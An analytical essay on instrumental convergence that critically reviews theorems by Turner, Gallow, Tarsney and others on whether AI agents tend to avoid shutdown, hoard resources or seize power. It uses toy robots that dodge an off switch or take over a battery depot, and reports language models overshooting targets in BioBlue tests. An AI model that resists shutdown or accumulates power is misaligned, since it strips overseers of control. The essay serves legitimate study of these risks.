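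All of these choosers use a single list of utilities. The paper's broadest ready-made result also assumes one list, and it covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. But the general definition of retargetability is broader, so an agent's settings could include the scores that each of its drives gives to each outcome. Whether context-dependent drives satisfy the definition then depends on how the agent makes its choices.

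The theorems can be applied to one decision in one context. Whatever the agent's weights are at that moment, they combine its drives into one total for each outcome. If we swap the scores of shutdown and the library in every drive, their totals swap too, and so does the choice. The count is again three in four.

This fails if thinking about an option changes the weights. Suppose training has given the robot a habit of holding still whenever an engineer reaches for the switch, and the habit overrides everything else. Swapping the scores then doesn't change what the robot does, because it doesn't use them. Turner and Tadepalli mention a chooser of this kind, which always picks the same option, as an example that is not retargetable.

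It can also fail over a series of decisions. Suppose the robot, while still running, returns to the fork every time its context changes, and its totals in each context are independent of its totals in the others. Each time, it chooses as though its present weights were permanent. In each context there is a one in four chance that shutdown ranks highest. The share of robots still running is 75% after one context, 56% after two and 42% after three. By then most have shut down, although in every context most of the robots at the fork preferred not to. If their weights were constant, each robot would make the same choice every time, and 75% would run indefinitely.

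The relabelling argument fails here because shutdown is irreversible. A robot that ranks shutdown highest in the morning and the library highest in the afternoon shuts down in the morning. If we swap shutdown and the library in both rankings, the robot goes to the library in the morning but still shuts down in the afternoon.

The same arithmetic is alarming if the irreversible step is a grab for power. If seizing the building ranks highest in only a quarter of contexts, and nobody can take the building back, 58% of the robots will have seized it by the third context. Real contexts overlap more than this, since some drives are active in most of them. An agent that foresaw its own changes might also guard against them, as the robot in Turner's diamond story did. But to assess an agent with context-dependent drives, an assessor needs to know which steps are irreversible and how often the agent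 will get a chance to take them, and the theorems don't provide either piece of information.

### What staying switched on leads to

Thorstad objects that even where the theorems apply, they support the wrong premise. The argument for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Turner and colleagues' results are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals may have a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. Thorstad argues that the results matter mainly once an agent already has a catastrophic goal, because they explain why people might not be able to stop it.

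The robot in the corridor supports his point. In three cases out of four it avoids the switch, and then it sits in a library. Seizing resources is a further step, and Turner and colleagues explicitly offer only a conjecture about it: optimal agents that discount the future very little will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a theorem about taking resources, but its result depends on how much the agent cares about the region it would take them from, which is the point in dispute.

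A defender can reply that resisting shutdown is serious even without a catastrophe. Operators limit the damage from all their other mistakes by being able to switch a system off, so a result about shutdown would matter to an assessor even if it implied nothing about world domination. This reply seems right, but it defends a weaker claim than one about catastrophe.

### Counting dreams

Thorstad's next objection is that the same counting argument can also favour harmless behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If the robot had nine dream states in place of the switch, nine of its twelve possible resting places would be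 dreams, and it would go to Dreamland three times in four.

If defenders accept this, designers can easily make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If defenders reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them about equally, they are no longer counting states, so they can't argue that shutdown is unlikely merely because it is a single state.

Defenders do better to take the second course and count only differences that an agent might plausibly care about. If all nine dreams must have the same reward, they count as one resting place, and the robot again prefers the rooms three times in four. The outside world surely contains more differences worth caring about than a set of dreams about sheep. But the answer reversed without any change in the building, only because of an assumption about what agents find alike. Someone who can say which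 differences matter to an agent already knows a good deal about its drives, and the theorem cannot replace that knowledge.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

An actual agent acts on its own values, not on relabelled versions of them. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that does not motivate him to do it, and it was not mere luck that he ended up with the values he has. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime, but does not make him any more likely to commit a crime.

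Facts about relabelling could still matter if an agent might easily have acquired the relabelled values. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already described how this could happen for an agent that meets a situation unlike anything in its training and has to choose whether to shut down. Many reward functions would make its behaviour during training optimal, and these functions can assign different rewards to states it never visited. Swapping the rewards of two such states gives a function that fits the training just as well.

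In the model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could revisit enough for the discounted visits to total more than one. Swapping the two rewards then makes staying on optimal. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 99% for 99 states.

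This approach counts only the values that training does not rule out, which improves on counting all values. But it relies on demanding assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar state openly. They treat the agent's learned goal as a reward function and assume the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent discounts future rewards only slightly, and that from the new situation it cannot reach any state it encountered in training.

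The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every goal consistent with training is equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that learned goals are less arbitrary than that. Researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but one that closely resembled the right one, and it did not start to favour some arbitrary spot. If drives extend to situations that resemble the training ones, an aversion to locking people out that the agent learned in training could carry over to buildings it has never seen, and so could a habit of gathering keys.

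The ban on negative rewards excludes the agents most likely to shut down willingly, those for which continuing to run would be worse than nothing. They include agents with mixed motives whose aversion to staying on outweighs everything they could enjoy by doing so.

Thorstad would say that training does far more to determine an agent's values than this model allows. As evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the harm to people. This is some evidence that training instils competing concerns without anyone listing them, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act, because a system can correctly describe a moral concern without having one strong enough to stop it from causing harm.

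### Turner's own doubts

By 2022, Turner doubted that results about reward functions carried over to trained agents. His paper with Tadepalli notes in a footnote that it uses "reward function" somewhat loosely for a trained agent's goals, and cites his argument that agents need not pursue reward. If he is right, proving that most reward functions favour staying on does not show that most trained agents would want to stay on.

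The 2022 theorem can still partly apply despite this doubt, because we can treat the training process as the thing that chooses. The reward function is then a setting of that process, and the outcome is whatever the trained agent does. The agent doesn't have to want reward, as long as training with different rewards would produce agents that reach different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities, and they present the extension to advanced AI as speculation.

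Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will produce an agent that leaves. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room, so swapping the reward for keys with the reward for swords can make the agent leave. They expect more capable training methods to be easier to retarget in general, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

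With this version, an assessor can also run an experiment instead of counting relabellings, at least for small systems. The assessor could train many copies with the rewards that designers might realistically use, give each copy a chance to avoid being switched off in several contexts, and count how many take it. This would work however many drives the copies have, and the result would not depend on every relabelling being equally likely.

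## Predicting choices when desires are unknown

Theorems about reward functions assume that an agent adds up rewards from the states it passes through. Many desires don't fit this assumption. For example, a woman who wants to finish her novel before her sister finishes hers cares about the order of two events, and neither event has a fixed value on its own. Decision theory can easily represent her desire because it lets an agent rank whole courses of events.

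### Drawing desires at random

Gallow uses decision theory to study a hypothetical superintelligent agent called Sia. Her desire function *D* assigns a number to every possible world, meaning a complete history that includes her own choices. She picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow draws *D* at random, subject to three conditions. Every world has the same expected desirability, each world's desirability is distributed symmetrically around that average, and how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

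Under these conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act *A* to act *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*. If *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* when she does *A*, the difference between the two expected utilities is

$$\sum_W \left[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\right] D(W)$$

Each *D*(*W*), measured from the average, is as likely to be positive as negative. The draws are independent, so the same is true of their sum, even if *A* is seizing the power grid and *B* is watering the plants. In a one-off choice, then, no act has more than a 50% chance of being Sia's favourite, because a favourite has to beat every rival and each act has only an even chance against any one of them.

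With three or more options, though, some acts can be likelier than others, and Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose he draws the desirability of every world from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of act *A* then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The value of an act that is certain to lead to one world has a standard deviation of σ. For an act that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds, the standard deviation is σ/2, because high and low draws partly cancel. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If Sia has one certain act and two four-way gambles, she picks the certain act about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

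Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she prefers of two worlds. If she changes them, she gets one world, in which she has the new desires and prize *a*. The best of two draws beats a third draw two times in three when all three come from the same distribution, so she is more likely to keep her desires. (One objection, in *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, is that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it still has.)

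For similar reasons, Sia tends to keep later choices open. Suppose she sees a different prize on each of ten days and must take one, which ends the game. Nine of her ten possible plans begin by waiting, so she waits on the first day nine times in ten. The same arithmetic gave the robot in the corridor a three-in-four chance of avoiding the switch.

In more complicated games, the result can depend on how Sia plans. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later self will want to do and takes that as given. Gallow finds the bias towards keeping choices open in both kinds of agent.

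### Why survival and resources are missing

None of these biases favours survival or resources as such. Gallow's random draw treats worlds in which Sia dies early like any others, so she is as likely to want such a world as one in which she lives for a million years. The biases favour survival only when it comes with more choices or more certainty, which it doesn't always do.

Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only playing can lead to further choices, so the bias towards keeping choices open favours it. With a limit of two rounds and normally distributed desires, she plays at least one round about 64% of the time.

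In the example, having choices is separate from staying alive only because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. Outside such games, agents usually have more choices if they stay alive.

Gallow's case about technology and cognitive enhancement is stronger. Sia can't easily foresee what she would choose with a better mind, so improving her mind may leave more to chance. He is also unsure whether a bias towards more choices would count against humanity. People might threaten Sia's survival, but she might also have fewer decisions to make in a world without them.

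### What the best plans have in common

Commenting on a draft of Gallow's paper, Jeremy Gillen objected that comparing two particular plans answers the wrong question. Let plan *A* be a million small changes to the world, and plan *B* one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as the reverse. But there are many other plans, and almost all of the best ones could still begin by improving technology, which is what Gillen thinks instrumental convergence means.

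The ten-prize example shows that the objection is right about the logic. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet nine times in ten her best plan starts with waiting. The bias Gallow himself finds towards keeping choices open is a result of this kind, so the objection does not refute his theorems. It does undercut an inference he made when discussing the draft, where he argued that any plan involving self-preservation is as likely to be better than any other plan as worse. That does not settle whether most of the best plans involve self-preservation.

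A harder case for Gallow is an improvement that gives the agent no extra choices. Suppose an agent has up to ten moves to turn a dial that starts at 0, and wants it to end as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. Each move turns the dial one notch either way, but the agent can use one move to fit a gear that makes each later move turn the dial ten notches. Without the gear, the dial can't get beyond 10 in either direction, so for 180 of the 201 targets, or about 90%, the best plan includes fitting the gear.

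Gallow assumes that an agent's liking one world is no evidence about whether it likes another. His conditions therefore exclude the dial-turner, which likes neighbouring settings of the dial almost equally. Agents moved by drives are usually like the dial-turner in that their likings for different outcomes are related. A drive for warmth favours every warm outcome, so an agent's liking one of them is evidence that it likes the rest.

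In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gallow defends his way of sampling desires as the most natural one he could find and asks anyone who rejects it to propose another. That is a fair request of someone who claims to know nothing about the agent, but an assessor may know some of the agent's drives.

### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a different model and gets results more favourable to instrumental convergence. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. At any point in the tree, the agent's power depends on which lotteries it could still bring about through its choice of strategy.

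Tarsney also draws the agent's utilities at random, but he does not assume they are independent. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. The swapping assumption still excludes the dial-turner, because a swap could give a high utility to one number and low utilities to its neighbours.

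He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more than less, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every probability distribution that meets his requirements. His results for four kinds of power follow.

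| Kind of power | When one position has more of it than another | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and some extra ones | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some extra ones | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It extends a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries in every direction | Strict |

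When one set of lotteries includes another, the agent can't do worse with the larger set, because it can still pick whatever it would have picked from the smaller one. For each extra lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set. Small changes to those functions preserve that ranking, so the agent has a positive probability of having such a function, which makes the larger set the more likely choice.

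Interiority gives a stronger result because every agent that prefers one outcome to another can gain from it. The larger set extends in every direction past the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set, so the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might increase an agent's power in roughly this way. An agent would also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain this kind of power.

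These kinds of power require one position to offer everything the other does, which is rare in real choices. Relabelling relaxes this requirement. If one position offers a relabelled copy of another's lotteries, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either position, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. But the extra lotteries may not make an agent more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. One is a relabelled copy, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other has probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, with or without the extra lottery.

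Permuted interiority removes these ties. Some utility functions rank the original set and its relabelled copy equally. These functions rank the larger set above both, because it surrounds the copy. The larger set still ranks first if we change the functions slightly to put the original just ahead of the copy. These cases make a random agent more likely to choose the larger set than the original.

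Tarsney uses the same framework to partly vindicate the claim that survival is a convergent instrumental goal. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so being alive gives an agent at least as much power. Free information also never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can ignore it.

His conclusion about survival differs from Gallow's largely because the two define outcomes differently. Gallow's outcomes are worlds, which include whether the agent was alive, so a living agent can't get the dead agent's lottery by doing nothing. More generally, if outcomes include every choice, different choices never lead to the same outcome, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them. An assessor therefore has to know whether the agent cares only about how things turn out or also about what it does to bring them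 about. Thorstad, for example, cares about both, since he would not rob a bank even to fund good causes.

### Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The power to exclude lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. The power to boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/12 each.

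An easy-to-please agent values nine of the ten outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. If it excludes the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it boosts a good one, the bad one still has a 1/12 chance of happening, so the agent's expected utility is 11/12, or about 0.92. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Excluding a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/9, or about 0.11, while boosting the good one gives it 0.25.

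| Agent | Power to exclude one outcome | Power to boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney's conditions allow one distribution that almost always produces easy-to-please agents and another that almost always produces hard-to-please ones, so either kind can be the typical random agent. Any ranking that puts one of these powers above the other will therefore be wrong for one of the distributions.

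For an agent that values *k* of the ten outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0, excluding a bad outcome gives an expected value of *k*/9, and boosting a good one gives (*k* + 2)/12. These are equal when *k* is 6. The agent prefers to boost when *k* is less than 6 and to exclude when *k* is 7, 8 or 9.

Whether an agent is hard or easy to please depends on how its drives combine as well as how many it has. Suppose an agent has three independent drives, each satisfied by half of all outcomes. It will be content with an eighth of outcomes if it needs all three drives satisfied, but with seven eighths if it needs at least one. An assessor who counted the drives correctly but did not ask how they combine could still predict the wrong kind of power-seeking.

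### When the power on offer is nearly absolute

Tarsney finds a more reliable prediction for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent that maximises expected utility would rank absolute power at least as high as any other position, since it could then secure its favourite outcome. Such power is probably impossible in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries available, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would be nearly as attractive.

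Agents would still differ in how much they would risk for absolute power. Suppose an agent with no control faces ten equally likely outcomes. It can bid for absolute power, but if the bid fails, it gets an outcome it values at 0. The easy-to-please agent expects 0.9 without bidding, so it bids only if its chance of success is above 90%. The hard-to-please agent expects 0.1, so it bids whenever its chance is above 10%.

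Tarsney makes the same qualification in general terms. Near-absolute power will tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. He expects the result to predict much less in a world with many powerful rivals, where nobody could hope for near-absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

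### What it takes to promote a goal

The informal argument for convergence relies on the idea that resources "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this idea needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one natural account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then need to specify the baseline for that comparison.

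Comparing the act with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is the best way to succeed. Comparing it with not doing it can fail too. Suppose a job applicant will certainly get the post if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and would email the dean if he did not email the head. Emailing the head guarantees him the job but does not make it more likely, because he would have got it anyway.

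We also can't measure an act against the probability of success just before it. Sharadin imagines an academic who is very likely to publish regularly and so has a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing only sporadically would give him a 75% chance, so by this measure it would count against his goal, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare the act with a specific alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes nearly every goal, but that is alarming only if the agent has no other options. He rejects the worrying claim that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes nearly every goal. A million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of gum right now, and it would defeat the goal of belonging to the middle class.

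More resources would help with open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. But Sharadin argues that pursuing extreme resources can be harder and riskier than pursuing moderate ones, so it doesn't necessarily make success more likely, even for these goals.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more closely match the goal's content. Owning an extra dollar does not make the world more like one in which someone has bought gum, so on this account it does not promote the goal of buying gum. This seems to prove too much, because a penniless person who wants gum has a good reason to earn a dollar, even though earning it doesn't mean she has bought any. We can explain that reason by counting what she will do with the dollar, but then we must also count what an agent would do with extreme resources. Sharadin notes that defenders of the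 account usually combine it with one based on probability.

He is right to demand a comparison when people loosely call resources useful. This demand does not undermine Gallow's or Tarsney's theorems, which already compare the options in a particular decision. The gum example also depends on a goal that is quick and easy to achieve, unlike the goal of Bostrom's agent, which keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

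### Where mixed motives break the assumptions

All three philosophers assume an agent that reasons correctly from its goals to its actions. Gallow and Tarsney also give it a single function that ranks everything it might bring about. Sharadin assumes less. On his account, an agent has a reason to act if the act promotes any one of its goals. This suits an agent with many drives, but it doesn't settle which reason prevails when the drives conflict, and he sets aside how strong the reasons are.

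An agent whose drives have fixed weights meets the requirement for a single function. The assumption that this function is drawn at random is doubtful, as it is for relabelled reward functions, because training may give many agents the same drives.

Context-dependent drives break a more basic assumption, that agents are certain their utilities will not change. Tarsney's proof about inclusion relies on this assumption when it treats an extra option as harmless, but an extra option harms the translator. On Monday morning, a booth booking she cannot change is worth 8 to her, while one she can change is worth only 6, because she will end up with the same booth after paying two fees. If she foresees this, she will prefer the booking that gives her less power. A resolute translator could keep the flexible booking and ignore her afternoon wishes, but an assessor would need evidence that she is resolute.

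An agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function to draw, so neither Gallow's nor Tarsney's proofs apply directly. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption. He is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited by other agents.

He also leaves aside agents that are averse to seeking power, as opposed to having it. Such an aversion could outweigh any benefit, so he thinks allowing for it would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that the weaker forms might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it.

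Suppose power is worth 0.2 to every agent in a group, and each agent's attitude to seeking it adds a value between −1 and 1, all equally likely. Then 60% seek power. But if training makes them all averse to seeking it, the share falls, as it did among the robots that disliked having locked out their engineer.

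## Testing whether satiable drives remove the motive to accumulate

An agent whose drives can all be satisfied might stop gathering resources, just as people stop eating when they have had enough. The examples so far support different answers. Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver a quart of milk quickly, has no use for a hoard, but Bostrom's agent, which wants exactly 32 paperclips, keeps acquiring resources to check the paperclips. Much depends on what kind of limit a drive has, and writers use the word "bounded" for at least four kinds.

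### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a robot runs a weather station in the mountains and uses one battery a day.

A capped utility function stops rising at some level. The robot might assign 1 to any future in which the station runs for the next 30 days, and 0 to any other. No outcome is worth more than 1, but the robot still prefers a 99% chance of keeping the station running to a 98% chance, and more batteries may raise the chance from 98% to 99%.

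A satisficing rule accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 90% chance of success. Once a modest plan passes, the robot has no reason to look for a bigger one or to avoid one.

A drive with a set point favours one level over any lower or higher one. If the robot wants its hut at 20 degrees, it stops wanting more heat at 20 and wants less above that. It may still want more fuel, because fuel in the shed doesn't warm the hut.

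With diminishing returns, each extra unit adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. The thousandth temperature reading is worth less to the robot than the tenth, but it is still worth having if getting it uses no resources.

| Kind of limit | What happens to the wish for more resources |
|---|---|
| Capped utility function | Shrinks as success becomes more likely, and stops only at certainty |
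| Satisficing rule | Stops being a reason once a plan passes, but the agent may still take more |
| Set point | Stops for the thing itself, and persists for whatever keeps it at the set level |
| Diminishing returns | Shrinks but persists until costs outweigh it |

An agent with several drives is only as satiable as its least satiable drive. Suppose ten of the robot's drives are capped and fully satisfied, and an eleventh gives it a very slight preference for more batteries, however many it has. The ten satisfied drives give it no reason to prefer more batteries or fewer, so the eleventh alone determines its choice. A weak drive can therefore determine what an agent does with its spare time, unless some other drive counts against acquiring more.

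### The price of certainty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the point about checking to an AI that must make a million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it always expects to gain something by counting again. Bostrom allows exceptions for an AI that has a special kind of motivation system or a final goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects.

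An agent with many drives may meet the second exception even if no one designed a penalty. Each recount uses about the same amount of time and materials that could have served the agent's other drives, however little certainty it adds. Suppose the chance of a miscount starts at one in a thousand and each recount cuts it tenfold. The first recount adds 0.0009 to the chance of success, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. If each recount sets the other drives back by 0.00005 on the same scale, the agent recounts twice and stops.

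The weather station shows how the same reasoning sets the size of a hoard. The robot needs one battery a day for 30 days, and each day's battery arrives with probability 0.9. A missed delivery never arrives later, so the robot gets through the month if it starts with at least as many spare batteries as there are missed deliveries. With a reserve of *r*, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{30-k}$$

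| Spare batteries | Chance of lasting 30 days | Added by the last battery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 23.6 points |
| 4 | 82% | 17.7 points |
| 5 | 93% | 10.2 points |
| 6 | 97% | 4.7 points |
| 7 | 99% | 1.8 points |
| 8 | 99.8% | 0.6 points |

The robot misses three deliveries on average, but a reserve of three batteries is too small about one time in three, so a capped goal still gives it good reason to hold more than it expects to use. If each spare battery takes 0.02 from its other drives, where running for the whole month is worth 1, the robot stops at six. If each takes 0.00001, it stops at twelve. Making the loss 2,000 times smaller only doubles the hoard, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that a more skilful agent would sacrifice less to acquire resources.

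A satisficing robot may accumulate more batteries than a maximising one. If it can keep a reserve of 0 to 30 batteries and picks at random among the plans with at least a 90% chance of success, it ends up with 17.5 on average. That is almost three times as many as the maximising robot keeps when it is penalised 0.02 for each battery.

The reply to Bostrom is weaker when the agent cannot increase its certainty in small steps. Suppose the robot has room for only five spare batteries, which leaves a 7% chance of failure, and it can remove that risk only by taking over the supply depot. The takeover then provides the whole gain of 0.07 at once, and the robot will leave the depot alone only if its other drives weigh against the takeover by more than that. A robot that cared only about the station would have no other drives to outweigh the gain.

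### Long needs and rivals

A robot that needed one battery on a single day would be certain to succeed with one spare. If it needed one every day, it would need a reserve of seven for a 99% chance of success over a month, and about 50 for the same chance over a year.

If the need never ends, any finite reserve eventually runs out, because the robot loses a battery every ten days on average and never receives more than one a day. It would do better to improve its supply. With a second, equally reliable supplier, both deliveries fail on only one day in a hundred. Two spare batteries then give the robot a 99.7% chance of lasting the month, even if it accepts only one battery a day. A need that never ends can therefore turn a motive to store things into a motive to control where they come from, even if the need is small and easily satisfied.

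Competition also increases the reserve the robot needs. If other stations compete for the same deliveries and the robot's chance of getting one falls to 0.8, seven spare batteries carry it through only 76% of the time, and it needs eleven to get back to 99%. If the other stations respond by building up their own reserves, deliveries become less reliable for everyone, and all of them have reason to store still more, even if none wants more than one battery a day.

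Scarcity can also make a cautious agent take risks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies how survival pressure can make agents either risk-seeking or risk-averse. The weather station shows why both can happen. Suppose the robot is offered a bet with even odds of winning or losing one battery. With five in reserve, it refuses because the bet would lower its chance of lasting the month from 93% to 90%. With only one in reserve, it accepts because the bet would raise its chance from 18% to 23%. Its goal is the same in both cases. Someone who had watched the robot only when it was well stocked would wrongly expect it to refuse the bet when it runs short.

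### Drives with a set point

Hunger and thirst are the usual examples of drives with a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) combined such drives with reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps internal quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, within a narrow range.

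The theory represents the animal's internal state *H* as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* explains, the drive is the distance between this point and the set point. With *h<sub>i</sub>* as the current level of quantity *i* and *h<sub>i</sub>*\* as its ideal level, the ordinary straight-line distance gives

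$$D(H) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(h_i^* - h_i\right)^2}$$

Here "drive", written *D*, means a single measure of total need, not one motive among several. The reward for an act is the amount by which it reduces *D*. Suppose an animal is four units short of energy and three short of water, so that *D* = √(16 + 9) = 5. A meal that restores four units of energy lowers *D* to 3 and earns a reward of 2. A second identical meal puts energy four units above its set point, which raises *D* back to 5 and earns −2, even though what the animal wants has not changed.

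Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward, on this definition, amounts to keeping the body stable. The algebra is short. If the animal discounts later rewards by γ per step, its total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\right] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

Nothing the animal does can alter its starting point, *D*(*H*<sub>0</sub>), so it can raise the total only by keeping its future needs low.

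The formula rules out overeating but not hoarding. Stored grain is not part of the animal's internal state, so it does not raise *D* as overeating would. It does reduce the risk of hunger next month, which the sum includes. Such an agent would stop eating at the set point but keep storing grain until more made almost no difference, much as many animals store food they are too full to eat.

A designer could also give the store a set point, say seven batteries. The agent would not want an eighth, but it would have a reason to guard the seven. A set point limits only the quantity it applies to, so an assessor has to consider separately everything that protects that quantity.

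### Choosing from ordinary plans

Another approach changes how an agent chooses its actions but not its goal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gave the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that people would ordinarily make for the same task. It ranks these plans by utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, which is the best tenth when *q* = 0.1. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million involves seizing the battery depot, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

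A quantilizer improves on the random satisficer, which treats a reserve of 30 batteries like one of five. If hardly anyone keeps 30 batteries, a quantilizer rarely will. But this protection depends on the base distribution, so a quantilizer that imitates hoarders will hoard. The protection also weakens as *q* shrinks. With *q* at one in a million, the quantilizer could seize the depot every time. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices, so a chance of one in 100,000 per choice becomes almost 10% over 10,000 choices.

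It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a defender of a rival proposal called training one an open problem.

### Whether language models keep to set levels

All of this assumes that an agent with a limited goal acts on the limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four tasks. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. One task was to harvest a resource without exhausting it. Another was to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and a third was to do the same with two quantities. The last was to divide a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns. After every step, the model saw the current levels and its reward, which fell if a regulated quantity went above its target.

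Both models mostly succeeded when they had to regulate one quantity. With two, they often began well and then drove one far past its target, although the two were independent. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within about ten units of their targets for 41 steps, then let the second rise to 227 above its target. In another, it took 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by five, with a few interruptions, until it was taking 325 at a time. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

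The task with two goods produced a similar failure. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku moved step by step from an even split to taking ten units of the first good and none of the second, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance helped, but even with it GPT-4o mini finished one trial with 125 and 1,105. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, adds that a model that goes wrong in this way usually does not recover.

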